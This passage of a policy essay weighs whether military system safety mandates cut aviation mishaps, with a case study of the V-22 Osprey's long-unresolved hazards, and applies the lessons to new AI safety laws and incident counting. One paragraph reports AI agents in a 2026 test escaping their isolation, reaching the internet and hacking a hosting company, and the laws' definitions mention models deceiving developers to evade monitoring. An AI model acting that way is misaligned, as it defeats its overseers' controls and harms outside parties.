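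Secrecy also limits the evidence. The released copy of the Fletcher report still has one recommendation blanked out. The Associated Press (2017) described an accident at Lima-02, a Minuteman site, using an Air Force report with many names redacted. Smaller accidents of this kind might reveal differences that silo explosions are too rare to show, but only if researchers could get a reasonably complete set of reports.

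Official safety judgments are also hard to test without a rate. A few months after the Damascus explosion, a panel judged Titan II "safe and supportable," according to Aviation Week (1981). By then, the force had lost two of its 54 silos in about 17 years. Whether that was safe depends on what loss rate the Air Force would accept.

A fairer test would compare versions of Minuteman, all of which used solid fuel. The first version was largely designed before the system safety requirement, while Minuteman II went on alert in 1966 and Minuteman III in 1970. If system safety made a large difference, the later versions should have had fewer equipment failures and dangerous incidents per silo-year at the same age. Checking this would require the Air Force to release its maintenance and incident records.

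## How far the requirements were carried out

The services carried out the system safety requirement unevenly, and for most of its first two decades the Navy did much of the work only on paper. This weak implementation makes it less likely that the requirement caused much of the decline in mishap rates, because it could reduce mishaps only through work that people actually did. Weak implementation could also make a good method look less effective than it is, as can happen in a drug trial if half the patients never take the drug.

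As a rough rule:

**Effect of the mandate = effect of the method when done properly × share of the fleet's mishap risk where people did it properly**

Suppose proper hazard analysis prevents 30 percent of an aircraft's mishaps, but only a quarter of programs do it properly. If all programs carry equal risk, the mandate lowers the fleet's mishap rate by 7.5 percent. A method that prevents only 10 percent of mishaps gives the same reduction if three quarters of programs do it properly. Distinguishing these cases requires separate evidence on compliance, because the fleet's mishap rate would be the same in both.

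### The Navy's practice in the 1970s

Banas looked for that kind of evidence in 1977. He held 13 interviews at five contractors and 12 with military safety staff, and promised not to attribute comments by name. The contractors' safety engineers ranked the Air Force's programs as the most effective, the Army's second and the Navy's last. They told him the Naval Air Systems Command had far too few people to judge the safety section of a bid or to check later that the contractor had done the work.

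MIL-STD-882 called for a first hazard analysis in the concept phase, while designers were still choosing between basic approaches. Banas found that none of the command's projects had included system safety in that phase. The cause was largely budgetary. A Navy project began with a three-page statement of what the fleet needed, and the Navy funded what the statement included. None of the command's statements had ever included system safety. A project manager might first ask for safety money when preparing to invite bids, long after the Navy had settled the budget, so the money had to come from something else. If Leveson is right that engineers make most safety-related design decisions in the concept phase, the Navy was skipping the most valuable part of system safety work.

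Banas also compared the command with the Air Force's Space and Missile Systems Organization:

| | Air Force organization | Naval Air Systems Command |
|---|---|---|
| How the safety office learned of new projects | Automatic notice | Usually rumor, bulletins, newspapers and magazines |
| Requests for bids it reviewed | All of them, 300 to 400 a year | Only those it tracked down |
| Training for inexperienced project safety staff | Usually a four-week university course | None |
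| Role of the joint safety working group | Members analyzed hazards and could make engineering decisions | Most members only advised |

Each of the Navy command's 23 project managers had a charter naming someone as the "Principal for Safety Matters." With one exception, nobody in these project offices had asked the safety office for help on their own initiative. The rapid growth in Navy projects with system safety requirements is therefore weak evidence of how much safety work people did.

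The comparison has weaknesses. Banas set out to show that barriers existed, and he studied an Air Force organization that bought missiles and satellites. The Air Force's aircraft programs may have been less orderly.

He also surveyed 20 commanding and executive officers from the fleet. Only nine had heard of system safety, while 17 had heard of the federal workplace safety law. Yet all 20 knew of potentially catastrophic hazards that they thought were likely to cause an accident. The command's safety office had never received a formal report labeled as a potential hazard, so people who knew of these hazards were not reporting them to the office that might have had them fixed.

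From 1975 to 1995, the Air Force's mishap rate fell by 46 percent and the combined Navy and Marine Corps rate fell by 70 percent. If compliance had been the main influence on mishap rates, the Air Force should have improved faster than the Navy. The naval services had more room to improve, and the contractors' ranking may not have applied to all 20 years, but the comparison is still hard to reconcile with a large effect from system safety.

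### Ten years later

By 1987 the Naval Air Systems Command's headquarters had two people, an engineer and a trainer, working on system safety for about 100 aviation programs. Jones counted about 20 engineers supporting them at the Naval Air Engineering Center in New Jersey and about two more in each of three aircraft directorates at the test center in Maryland. That makes roughly 28 people, or one for every three to four programs.

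The New Jersey engineers were mostly young and worked four or five hours' drive from headquarters. Their commanding officer sometimes gave them other work. Their funding was a more serious weakness. The engineering director of each aircraft project paid for the engineers' checks on that project and decided how much to spend.

The Navy's Inspector General found that programs were starting system safety too late and not continuing it through an aircraft's life. The Navy was using untrained staff, and contractors were using unqualified people to analyze hazards. In many purchases, program managers had left out system safety requirements. Audits by the Navy's Logistics Review Group also found that the Navy was failing to track and correct known hazards. Jones took these findings from the Naval Safety Center's 1986 request for more money, so the summary may be selective, but the inspectors and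 auditors were not asking for the money.

Supervision by the Defense Secretary's staff was also weak. In a 1984 study, Frola and Miller found that neither of the two offices under the Secretary that dealt with system safety had an experienced system safety professional. One office handled personnel and logistics, and the other handled research and engineering. In the first, system safety came under an official responsible for equal opportunity and safety policy, a combination whose logic Frola and Miller called "obscure."

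Some projects did much better. The F-18 had an extensive program, so the Navy could evidently do the work when a project's leaders wanted it. An engineer at McDonnell Douglas, which built the F-18, told Jones that contractors took system safety seriously if the government's program manager did, and that Air Force managers seemed to care about it more than Navy ones. If the F-18 was an exception, applying its results to the whole fleet would overstate what the mandate achieved.

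### The plateau of the 1990s

In 1996, after a rise in deaths, Congress called for a study of military aviation safety. The Pentagon assigned it to a panel of outside advisers that included Robert Dunn, the retired admiral who credits the Navy's reforms of the 1950s. The panel reported that the accident rate had leveled off after falling for two decades (Defense Science Board, 1997). It concluded that safety programs had done "an excellent job" of correcting the immediate causes of accidents but had addressed basic causes only to a limited extent.

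The immediate cause of a crash might be that a tired pilot misread an altitude, while the basic causes might be a confusing instrument and a schedule that left the crew short of sleep. A service can discipline or retrain the pilot and still have another crash from the same basic causes.

This criticism applies at least as much to accident investigation as to system safety. The board directed it at the services' safety centers, which mainly investigated accidents and shared the lessons. The board did not examine whether contractors were following MIL-STD-882. If the board was right, fixing the last error before each crash had helped the services a great deal but was no longer enough.

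The board also thought the budget discouraged prevention. The services concentrated on combat equipment and a low initial price, and had little incentive to buy safety equipment that would save lives and aircraft years later, especially for noncombat aircraft. The Defense Secretary had ordered new safety equipment in April 1996, but every service appeared to have trouble paying for it. The board proposed a dedicated fund that would grow to $200 million a year. Accidents cost about $1 billion a year, so the fund would have paid for itself if it had prevented about a fifth of the losses.

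### Explanations for the rise since 2013

Whether mishap rates have risen since 2013 depends partly on which year the comparison starts from. The Air Force's rate hit a record low in 2014, so almost any later year looks bad by comparison. But Congress was worried enough to create a commission in a 2018 defense law, after what *Chairman Garamendi's Opening Statement* called concerning trends, especially in the Navy and Marine Corps.

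The National Commission on Military Aviation Safety's *Report to the President and the Congress of the United States* (2020) put the losses for fiscal 2013 to 2020 at 224 lives, 186 aircraft and $11.6 billion. For 2013 to 2018 alone, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Air Safety Panel Recommends Flight Hour Increase, Emphasis on Maintenance, Steady Funding* (2020) gives 198 deaths and 157 destroyed aircraft in 6,079 incidents, most of which must have been too minor to count as Class A. If the two sets of figures count the same things, the yearly losses were:

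| Period | Aircraft destroyed per year | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1996, from the Defense Science Board | 67 | 108 |
| 2013 to 2018 | 26 | 33 |
| 2019 and 2020 | about 15 | 13 |

The services flew less in later years, so these counts overstate the improvement since 1996. Even so, the bad years of the 2010s were much less deadly than an ordinary year in the 1990s, and losses had already fallen by the time the commission reported.

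The commission concluded that the military needed more flying hours for pilots, more and better-trained mechanics, and faster delivery of spare parts. Dickstein (2020), in *Lack of training time, budget cuts among top contributors*, adds that units were deploying too often without enough training at home. Irregular funding from Congress had also left people scavenging for critical parts. *Survey of 198 Military Aviation Deaths Finds Insufficient Training, Fatigue Common Factors* (2020) lists fatigue among the key factors in many mishaps.

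These problems reinforce one another. A squadron without spare parts has fewer usable aircraft, so its pilots fly less and gain experience more slowly, and its mechanics have to do extra work to keep the remaining aircraft working.

MIL-STD-882 remained in force throughout, but a contract for analyzing a new design does little to keep a squadron of ten-year-old aircraft supplied with parts. A rise in mishap rates from causes such as parts shortages would therefore show that other influences can outweigh whatever system safety contributes, not that system safety had stopped working.

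The commission's evidence for the causes it identified had limits. According to The Columbian, the commission held confidential interviews with thousands of pilots, mechanics and other crew, and examined accident data from 2013 to 2018. Interviews are a good way to learn about exhaustion and missing parts, which people in a squadron see every day, but they are less likely to reveal a flaw in the steel of a gear. If every unit is short of flying hours, interviews also cannot show how many accidents the shortage caused.

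### The V-22 Osprey

The V-22 Osprey is a tiltrotor, which takes off like a helicopter and then tilts its rotors forward to fly like an airplane. The Marine Corps has flown it in service since 2007, the Air Force since 2009 and the Navy since about 2020. Four accidents in 2022 and 2023 killed 20 people. Two official reviews published on December 12, 2025, one by Congress's audit agency and one by the Naval Air Systems Command, describe in unusual detail what people in its safety program knew.

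Both found that the program had identified many serious hazards and left them unresolved for years. GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025) and later testimony by one of the agency's directors, Moldafsky (2026), in *Osprey Aircraft*, give these figures for June 2025:

| Osprey risk assessments | Number |
|---|---|
| Identified since 2010 | 79 |
| Closed | 45 |
| Open, with no analysis or response yet | 19 |
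| Under observation before a decision | 15 |
| Unresolved, leaving out six general hazards such as bird strikes | 28 |

The median age of those 28 was about nine years, and 17 of them had been unresolved for between six and 14 years.

The Navy's review also counted 28 unresolved risks for the Osprey, but it counted those that could kill someone or destroy an aircraft, so the two lists may not match. It found that only the F-35 fighter had more among Navy aircraft. The Osprey's risks had been open for more than ten years on average, compared with six for other Navy aircraft, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Navy investigation finds Osprey safety issues were allowed to grow for years* (2025).

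The Osprey had 12 Class A mishaps in four years, and seven involved failures of parts the program had already identified as risks, according to Defense One's *New GAO, Navy reports warn of serious V-22 Osprey safety risks* (2025). Five of the 12 had catastrophic outcomes.

The Air Current reports that 12 of the Osprey's unresolved risks were potentially catastrophic and likely to occur at least once per million flying hours. A manager might reasonably accept one such risk, but if each of the 12 caused one accident per million hours, together they would add 1.2 accidents per 100,000 hours, about equal to the recent mishap rate for all Navy and Marine Corps flying. The Navy checked the Osprey against airworthiness standards at certification but did not regularly recheck it as risks accumulated.

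The actual rate of catastrophic events has been lower, at about 0.4 per 100,000 flying hours. Six of the 12 risks have produced 74 events in flight, three of them catastrophic, over the Osprey's 840,000 flying hours.

### Two hazards the program knew about

Two mechanical faults account for 13 of the 20 deaths. One is in the clutch that connects each engine to its rotor. If the clutch slips and then suddenly grips again, it sends a surge of power that can break the transmission. The program first saw this in 2010. It redesigned and tested the clutch and changed the crews' procedures, but engineers did not fully understand the failure. On June 8, 2022, the same failure brought down a Marine Osprey in California and killed all five people aboard. Rosenberg reports in *US Marine Corps MV-22 crash traced to hard clutch engagement* that the investigation found no fault in the maintenance or the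 crew's conduct. Defense One (2023) counts the crash as the 16th such event since 2010.

In 2023 the program set a limit on how many hours the assembly containing the clutch could fly before being replaced. *V-22 Program Update* (Dougherty and Walsh, 2026), the Navy's testimony to Congress, reports more than 127,000 flying hours since then without another event. The Osprey flew at most about 713,000 hours before the limit, so at the old rate there would have been about three events in 127,000 hours. The probability of seeing none at that rate is no more than 6 percent. The limit probably works, and scheduled replacement is a much simpler remedy than a redesign. The Navy could have tried it years earlier if engineers had understood that the assembly's age mattered.

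The other fault is tiny impurities in the steel of the transmission's gears, which create weak points where a gear can crack. The manufacturing problem went back to 2006, but the program office did not formally assess or accept the risk until March 2024. Four months earlier, an Air Force Osprey had crashed off Japan, killing all eight aboard, after a gearbox failure likely caused by such an impurity.

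The program knew about the problem before the formal date. According to The Air Current, unpublished risk assessments show that the Navy had known about the impurities for over a decade without telling the people who flew the aircraft. An Osprey's crew gets a warning when metal chips appear in the gearbox oil, and before the crash pilots had considerable discretion over how to respond. A crew that knew about brittle gears would have had more reason to land at the first warning. The Air Current's *Flawed metal & failed communication* quotes the Air Force general in charge of special operations, who wrote that the program had given safety assessments "insufficient treatment" and communicated them poorly to the services.

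New gears made of cleaner steel began to reach the fleet in January 2026. The program estimated that they would cut the risk of catastrophic failure by 85 percent but still leave it above one per million hours. By that estimate, the risk with the old gears was more than 6.7 per million hours.

### Failure to find and failure to fix

The gear case and the clutch case went wrong at different steps:

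| Step | Clutch | Gears |
|---|---|---|
| Find the hazard | 2010, after it happened in flight | Known for over a decade before formal assessment in 2024 |
| Understand it | Incomplete for years | Apparently well enough to estimate the risk |
| Warn the crews | Yes, with new procedures | Not adequately before the 2023 crash |
| Control it | 2023 | Cleaner steel from 2026 |
| Finish the permanent fix | Planned for 2034 | Planned for 2033 |

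The F-14's safety program missed the hazard that caused the aircraft's coolant fires. On the Osprey, the program's staff already knew of the faulty parts behind all seven mishaps that the Navy attributed to part failures. Those seven mishaps are therefore not evidence that hazard analysis cannot find dangers.

System safety does not deserve full credit for finding these hazards either. The Osprey's clutch problem was discovered in flight, three years after the aircraft entered service, which is how hazards are found under the fly-fix-fly approach. System safety work should ideally have caught it during design. The formal process rated the problem and put it on a list, but neither step prevents an accident unless someone pays for a remedy.

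The Navy's review attributed the delays to a shortage of technical solutions, funding priorities and a lack of urgency. Three earlier reviews, in 2001, 2009 and 2017, had also produced action plans, but nobody had a system for tracking whether they were carried out. The three services' different missions and tolerances for risk made it harder to agree on a fix for the whole fleet.

Squadrons also told GAO that their top safety concerns included overstretched mechanics and new pilots who were qualifying faster and with less experience than before. The national commission had heard similar concerns. But the Osprey program office's formal process excluded these issues because each service manages its own people and training. Human errors in operating the aircraft made up more than half of the causes that investigators gave for serious Osprey accidents (138 of 242), so the process left out much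 of what was going wrong.

The Osprey is an extreme case. Its design is new and unusually complex, and inspectors examined it so closely because it had crashed. It also can't explain much of the wider rise in mishaps, because preventing all seven known part failures would have avoided fewer than two Class A mishaps a year, about 4 percent of the military's recent total. But the six-year average for other Navy aircraft suggests that slow repairs are a wider problem, though the Navy may have sensibly decided to accept some of those risks.

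The Navy disputes the impression of neglect. Dougherty, who commands the Naval Air Systems Command, and Walsh say that the program has eliminated 29 risks in 20 years and downgraded five more. GAO counts 45 risks as closed since 2010, but "closed" means that the program completed its remedies and accepted whatever risk remained. If both counts come from the same list, at least 16 of the 45 still exist in some form.

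By February 2026 the Navy had also reported closing 24 of the 32 recommendations from its own review. GAO still listed all five of its recommendations as open in July. A closed recommendation may mean only that a plan exists. Some Ospreys will fly with the old gears or clutch assemblies into the 2030s.

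## What this record means for judging AI safety mandates

A change in the number of serious AI incidents over the next few years will not by itself show whether the new AI safety laws are working. The Air Force had 16 years of mishap rates from before it required system safety work on aircraft, and analysts still cannot say how much that work contributed. AI regulators have less to work with because they have no official incident count from before the laws and no equivalent of flying hours for calculating rates, and their definition of a serious incident may soon change.

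### What the laws require

Like MIL-STD-882, these laws are process mandates. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers of "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon such as a biological or nuclear one, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evades control.

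Each company writes its own framework, and the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if the company violates it. A vague framework is harder to violate than a demanding one, so two companies that both comply may do very different amounts of safety work.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) closely follow California's law. The European Union's code of practice for the most advanced models contains comparable duties. Companies can follow the code or show in another way that they meet the underlying law, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

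| Mandate | When it applies | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | Company describes how it uses outside assessors |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | Same as California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 | 72 hours | Annual independent audit |
| EU rules and code | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Set by the code | Independent evaluators test models |

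The code also requires a company to send regulators a safety report before putting a model on the market, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes the code's requirement for outside evaluators.

Neither California nor New York requires an audit like Illinois's, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the final law does not. The Illinois auditor must judge whether the company has complied and assess its internal controls, but does not have to determine whether incidents have become rarer.

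### A serious incident that did not count

All three states define a "critical safety incident" as any of four events:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and does harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
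- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behavior do not count.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents, most of them copies of an unreleased model, with the usual safeguards off. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes how the agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, found a way to communicate. They then reached the internet together and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the event did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

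*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked the state to strengthen it. If legislators widen the law's definition of an incident to cover such events, the official count will rise even if AI is no more dangerous. Analysts could use counts of destroyed aircraft and deaths to check how the Pentagon's higher damage thresholds affected mishap rates, but AI has no such second measure yet. Regulators could create one by counting incidents under both the old and new definitions for several years.

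The set of companies covered may also change. Starting in 2027, a California agency must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and "large developer." Adding companies would increase the number of incidents, much as adding helicopters to a fleet of transports would raise its mishap rate.

### Exposure and detection

No single measure of exposure works as well for AI as flying hours do for aircraft. The number of users might suit a chatbot that gives dangerous advice, but it would be useless for the Hugging Face hack, which involved a model the public could not use. The number of hours agents ran with safeguards off would fit that case better, just as the number of propellant-loading exercises fit the Atlas missiles better than silo-years did.

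Detection is harder to adjust for. A destroyed aircraft is difficult to overlook, but a company can fail to notice that its model broke into a server. The number of reported incidents is therefore a product:

**Reported incidents = exposure × true incident rate × share detected and reported**

Suppose a law makes agents safer and also makes companies watch them more closely, while use doubles:

| Invented example | Before the law | After the law |
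|---|---|---|
| Hours of agent use | 100 million | 200 million |
| True incidents | 40 | 48 |
| True rate per 100 million hours | 40 | 24 |
| Share detected and reported | 25% | 75% |
| Reported incidents | 10 | 36 |
| Reported rate per 100 million hours | 10 | 18 |

The true rate has fallen by 40 percent, but companies report 3.6 times as many incidents. Even per hour of use, reported incidents have risen by 80 percent, so a critic could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the law had failed. The error can also go the other way if a company that fears penalties reads the definition narrowly, which would lower the count without preventing any incidents.

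Companies' voluntary figures already have this problem. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) notes that one developer publishes how many accounts it bans for breaking its rules. If that number doubled, the cause could be more misuse or better detection.

Two independent lists of incidents can give a rough estimate of how many incidents both missed. Suppose a developer's monitoring finds 20 incidents, outsiders report 15, and 10 are on both lists. The outsiders found half of the developer's incidents, so their 15 reports probably cover about half of all incidents. That makes the total about 30, and since the two lists together contain 25, about five were missed. This estimate will be too low if both groups tend to notice the same conspicuous incidents. California could try this method because its reporting portal accepts reports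 from both developers and the public, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The method would work only for a broader category than critical safety incidents, which should be very rare. Outsiders would also seldom see incidents inside a company.

### Why the staggered dates help so little

When states adopt a rule in different years, researchers can often compare the early adopters with the late ones. This comparison is less useful for AI safety laws than for speed limits, which apply only within a state, because the same few AI companies sell the same models everywhere. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three state laws have in effect created a national standard. A user in Texas, which is not one of the three states, gets a model whose developer already follows California's rules.

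New York's law will therefore change little when it takes effect in January 2027. It requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The main new duty is to report incidents sooner, which could help officials respond but will not necessarily make models safer.

The period before SB 53 is also a poor baseline. According to the law, the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. Four of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) had also agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. European enforcement began seven months after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI also has an obvious reason to change its testing after the Hugging Face hack, whatever the law requires. If incidents fell in 2027, each of these could partly explain the drop.

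Smaller developers and less capable models fall outside the main requirements, but they differ too much from the leading companies and their models to serve as a comparison group, just as tankers differ too much from fighters. The Illinois audits offer a slightly better test because they add a new kind of check. If the dangers that auditors examine became rarer after 2028 while other kinds of AI misuse did not, that would be modest evidence that the audits work. Sorting incidents this way would be at least as hard as separating material failures from operator mishaps.

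Experiments inside a company would be more convincing. A developer could add a new safeguard to a randomly chosen half of its internal agents and compare the two halves over the same months. The Navy's 1959 study of pilots was useful for a similar reason, though it did not assign pilots at random. A company's experiment would measure the effect of the safeguard, not the law, but a regulator could then ask whether the law had led the company to adopt it.

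### Where the comparison with aircraft breaks down

Supporters of MIL-STD-882 could attribute its slow start to slow fleet turnover, but AI companies replace their models within months. If a mandate improves how companies design models, nearly every leading model should reflect the improvement within a year or two. If no improvement appears by then, supporters will find it harder to blame slow turnover.

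But rapid replacement also keeps changing what is being measured. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect incidents to become more frequent and more serious as models grow more capable. If greater capability would have tripled the number of incidents and a mandate prevented a third of them, the number would still double. Incidents could therefore rise even under a fairly effective law.

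Safety measures against misuse are harder to evaluate than those against mechanical failures, because a criminal blocked by one company's model may switch to another's. The first company's incidents would then fall while the total harm stayed the same. Regulators would need to count harm across all models, including those the laws do not cover.

The worst outcomes may be too rare to give a useful rate. If a catastrophe would happen on average once in 20 years without the law, there is a 78 percent chance of seeing none in the law's first five years even if the law does nothing. Minuteman's engineers used fault trees to estimate the chance of an accidental launch. Such estimates are harder to make for AI because nobody has the kind of reliable failure rate for a model's judgment that engineers have for a relay.

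Researchers who want to apply system safety to AI recognize some of these limits. Heidy Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) argues that engineers should define the conditions in which a system will operate before they assess its risks. An aircraft has defined operating conditions, but people use a general-purpose model for tasks its developer never considered. Roel Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues that changing the model is not enough to make an AI system safe, because hazards also depend on who uses the system, for what, and under whose supervision. A law aimed mainly at developers will miss some of those hazards.

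Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 industry practitioners for *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm* (2023). They found that two established methods of hazard analysis could give useful structure to companies' risk assessments, but would be hard to fit into the fast-moving AI industry. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), Simon Mylius applied one of those methods, STPA, to a proposed way of controlling AI agents. He found that STPA could identify causes of failure that less structured analysis might miss. Like the hazards caught on the F-14 and PAVE LOW, his finding does not show how many accidents the method prevents.

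A critic could also object that the military was the customer, so it could refuse an aircraft, and a government official had to accept any remaining risk. Under SB 53, the developer itself decides whether to accept that risk. Singer and colleagues describe the law's purpose as generating evidence for future policy, so judging it only by incident rates would be somewhat unfair. Still, the evidence will reduce harm only if someone acts on it, and the Osprey program left known risks unresolved for years.

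### What regulators could record now

Researchers will not be able to answer most of these questions from the incident reports that SB 53 requires. Companies must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The state's form does not have to cover how much the company was using the model or whether anyone has fixed the problem. The individual reports are exempt from public records law, and officials will publish only anonymized totals. Outside researchers could learn little from those totals because there are so few developers and incidents.

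Four additional records would help:

| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Hours of agent use, with internal use and tests without safeguards listed separately | Whether incidents are rising faster than exposure |
| Each serious hazard, how the company found it, and whether a legal duty prompted the work | Whether the mandate finds hazards before they cause incidents |
| Dates when the company found, understood and fixed each hazard | Whether known dangers are piling up |
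| Staff time and money spent on safety work for each model | What the mandate costs |

Jones could not find the last record in the Navy's aircraft contracts. It would be easy to keep from the start but very hard to reconstruct later. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, companies also often lose or overwrite relevant information before they know an incident has happened, which is why the European Commission wants them to track it in advance.

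The average time to fix a hazard is misleading if it leaves out hazards that are still open. Suppose a company finds ten hazards, fixes six within a month, and leaves four open for a year. The average for the fixed hazards is at most one month, but it excludes the four worst cases. Regulators should therefore also publish how long open hazards have been open, and count a hazard as fixed only if the company has removed or controlled it. They should report hazards separately if the company has decided to accept the risk.

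New York may be able to collect some of this without a new law. According to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*, its AI office can add reporting requirements, such as follow-ups after an incident. Narayan proposes that states share confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators, which could also keep them from counting one incident three times. The office will need staff for this work. It made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), but the law lets the state charge large developers for the office's running costs.
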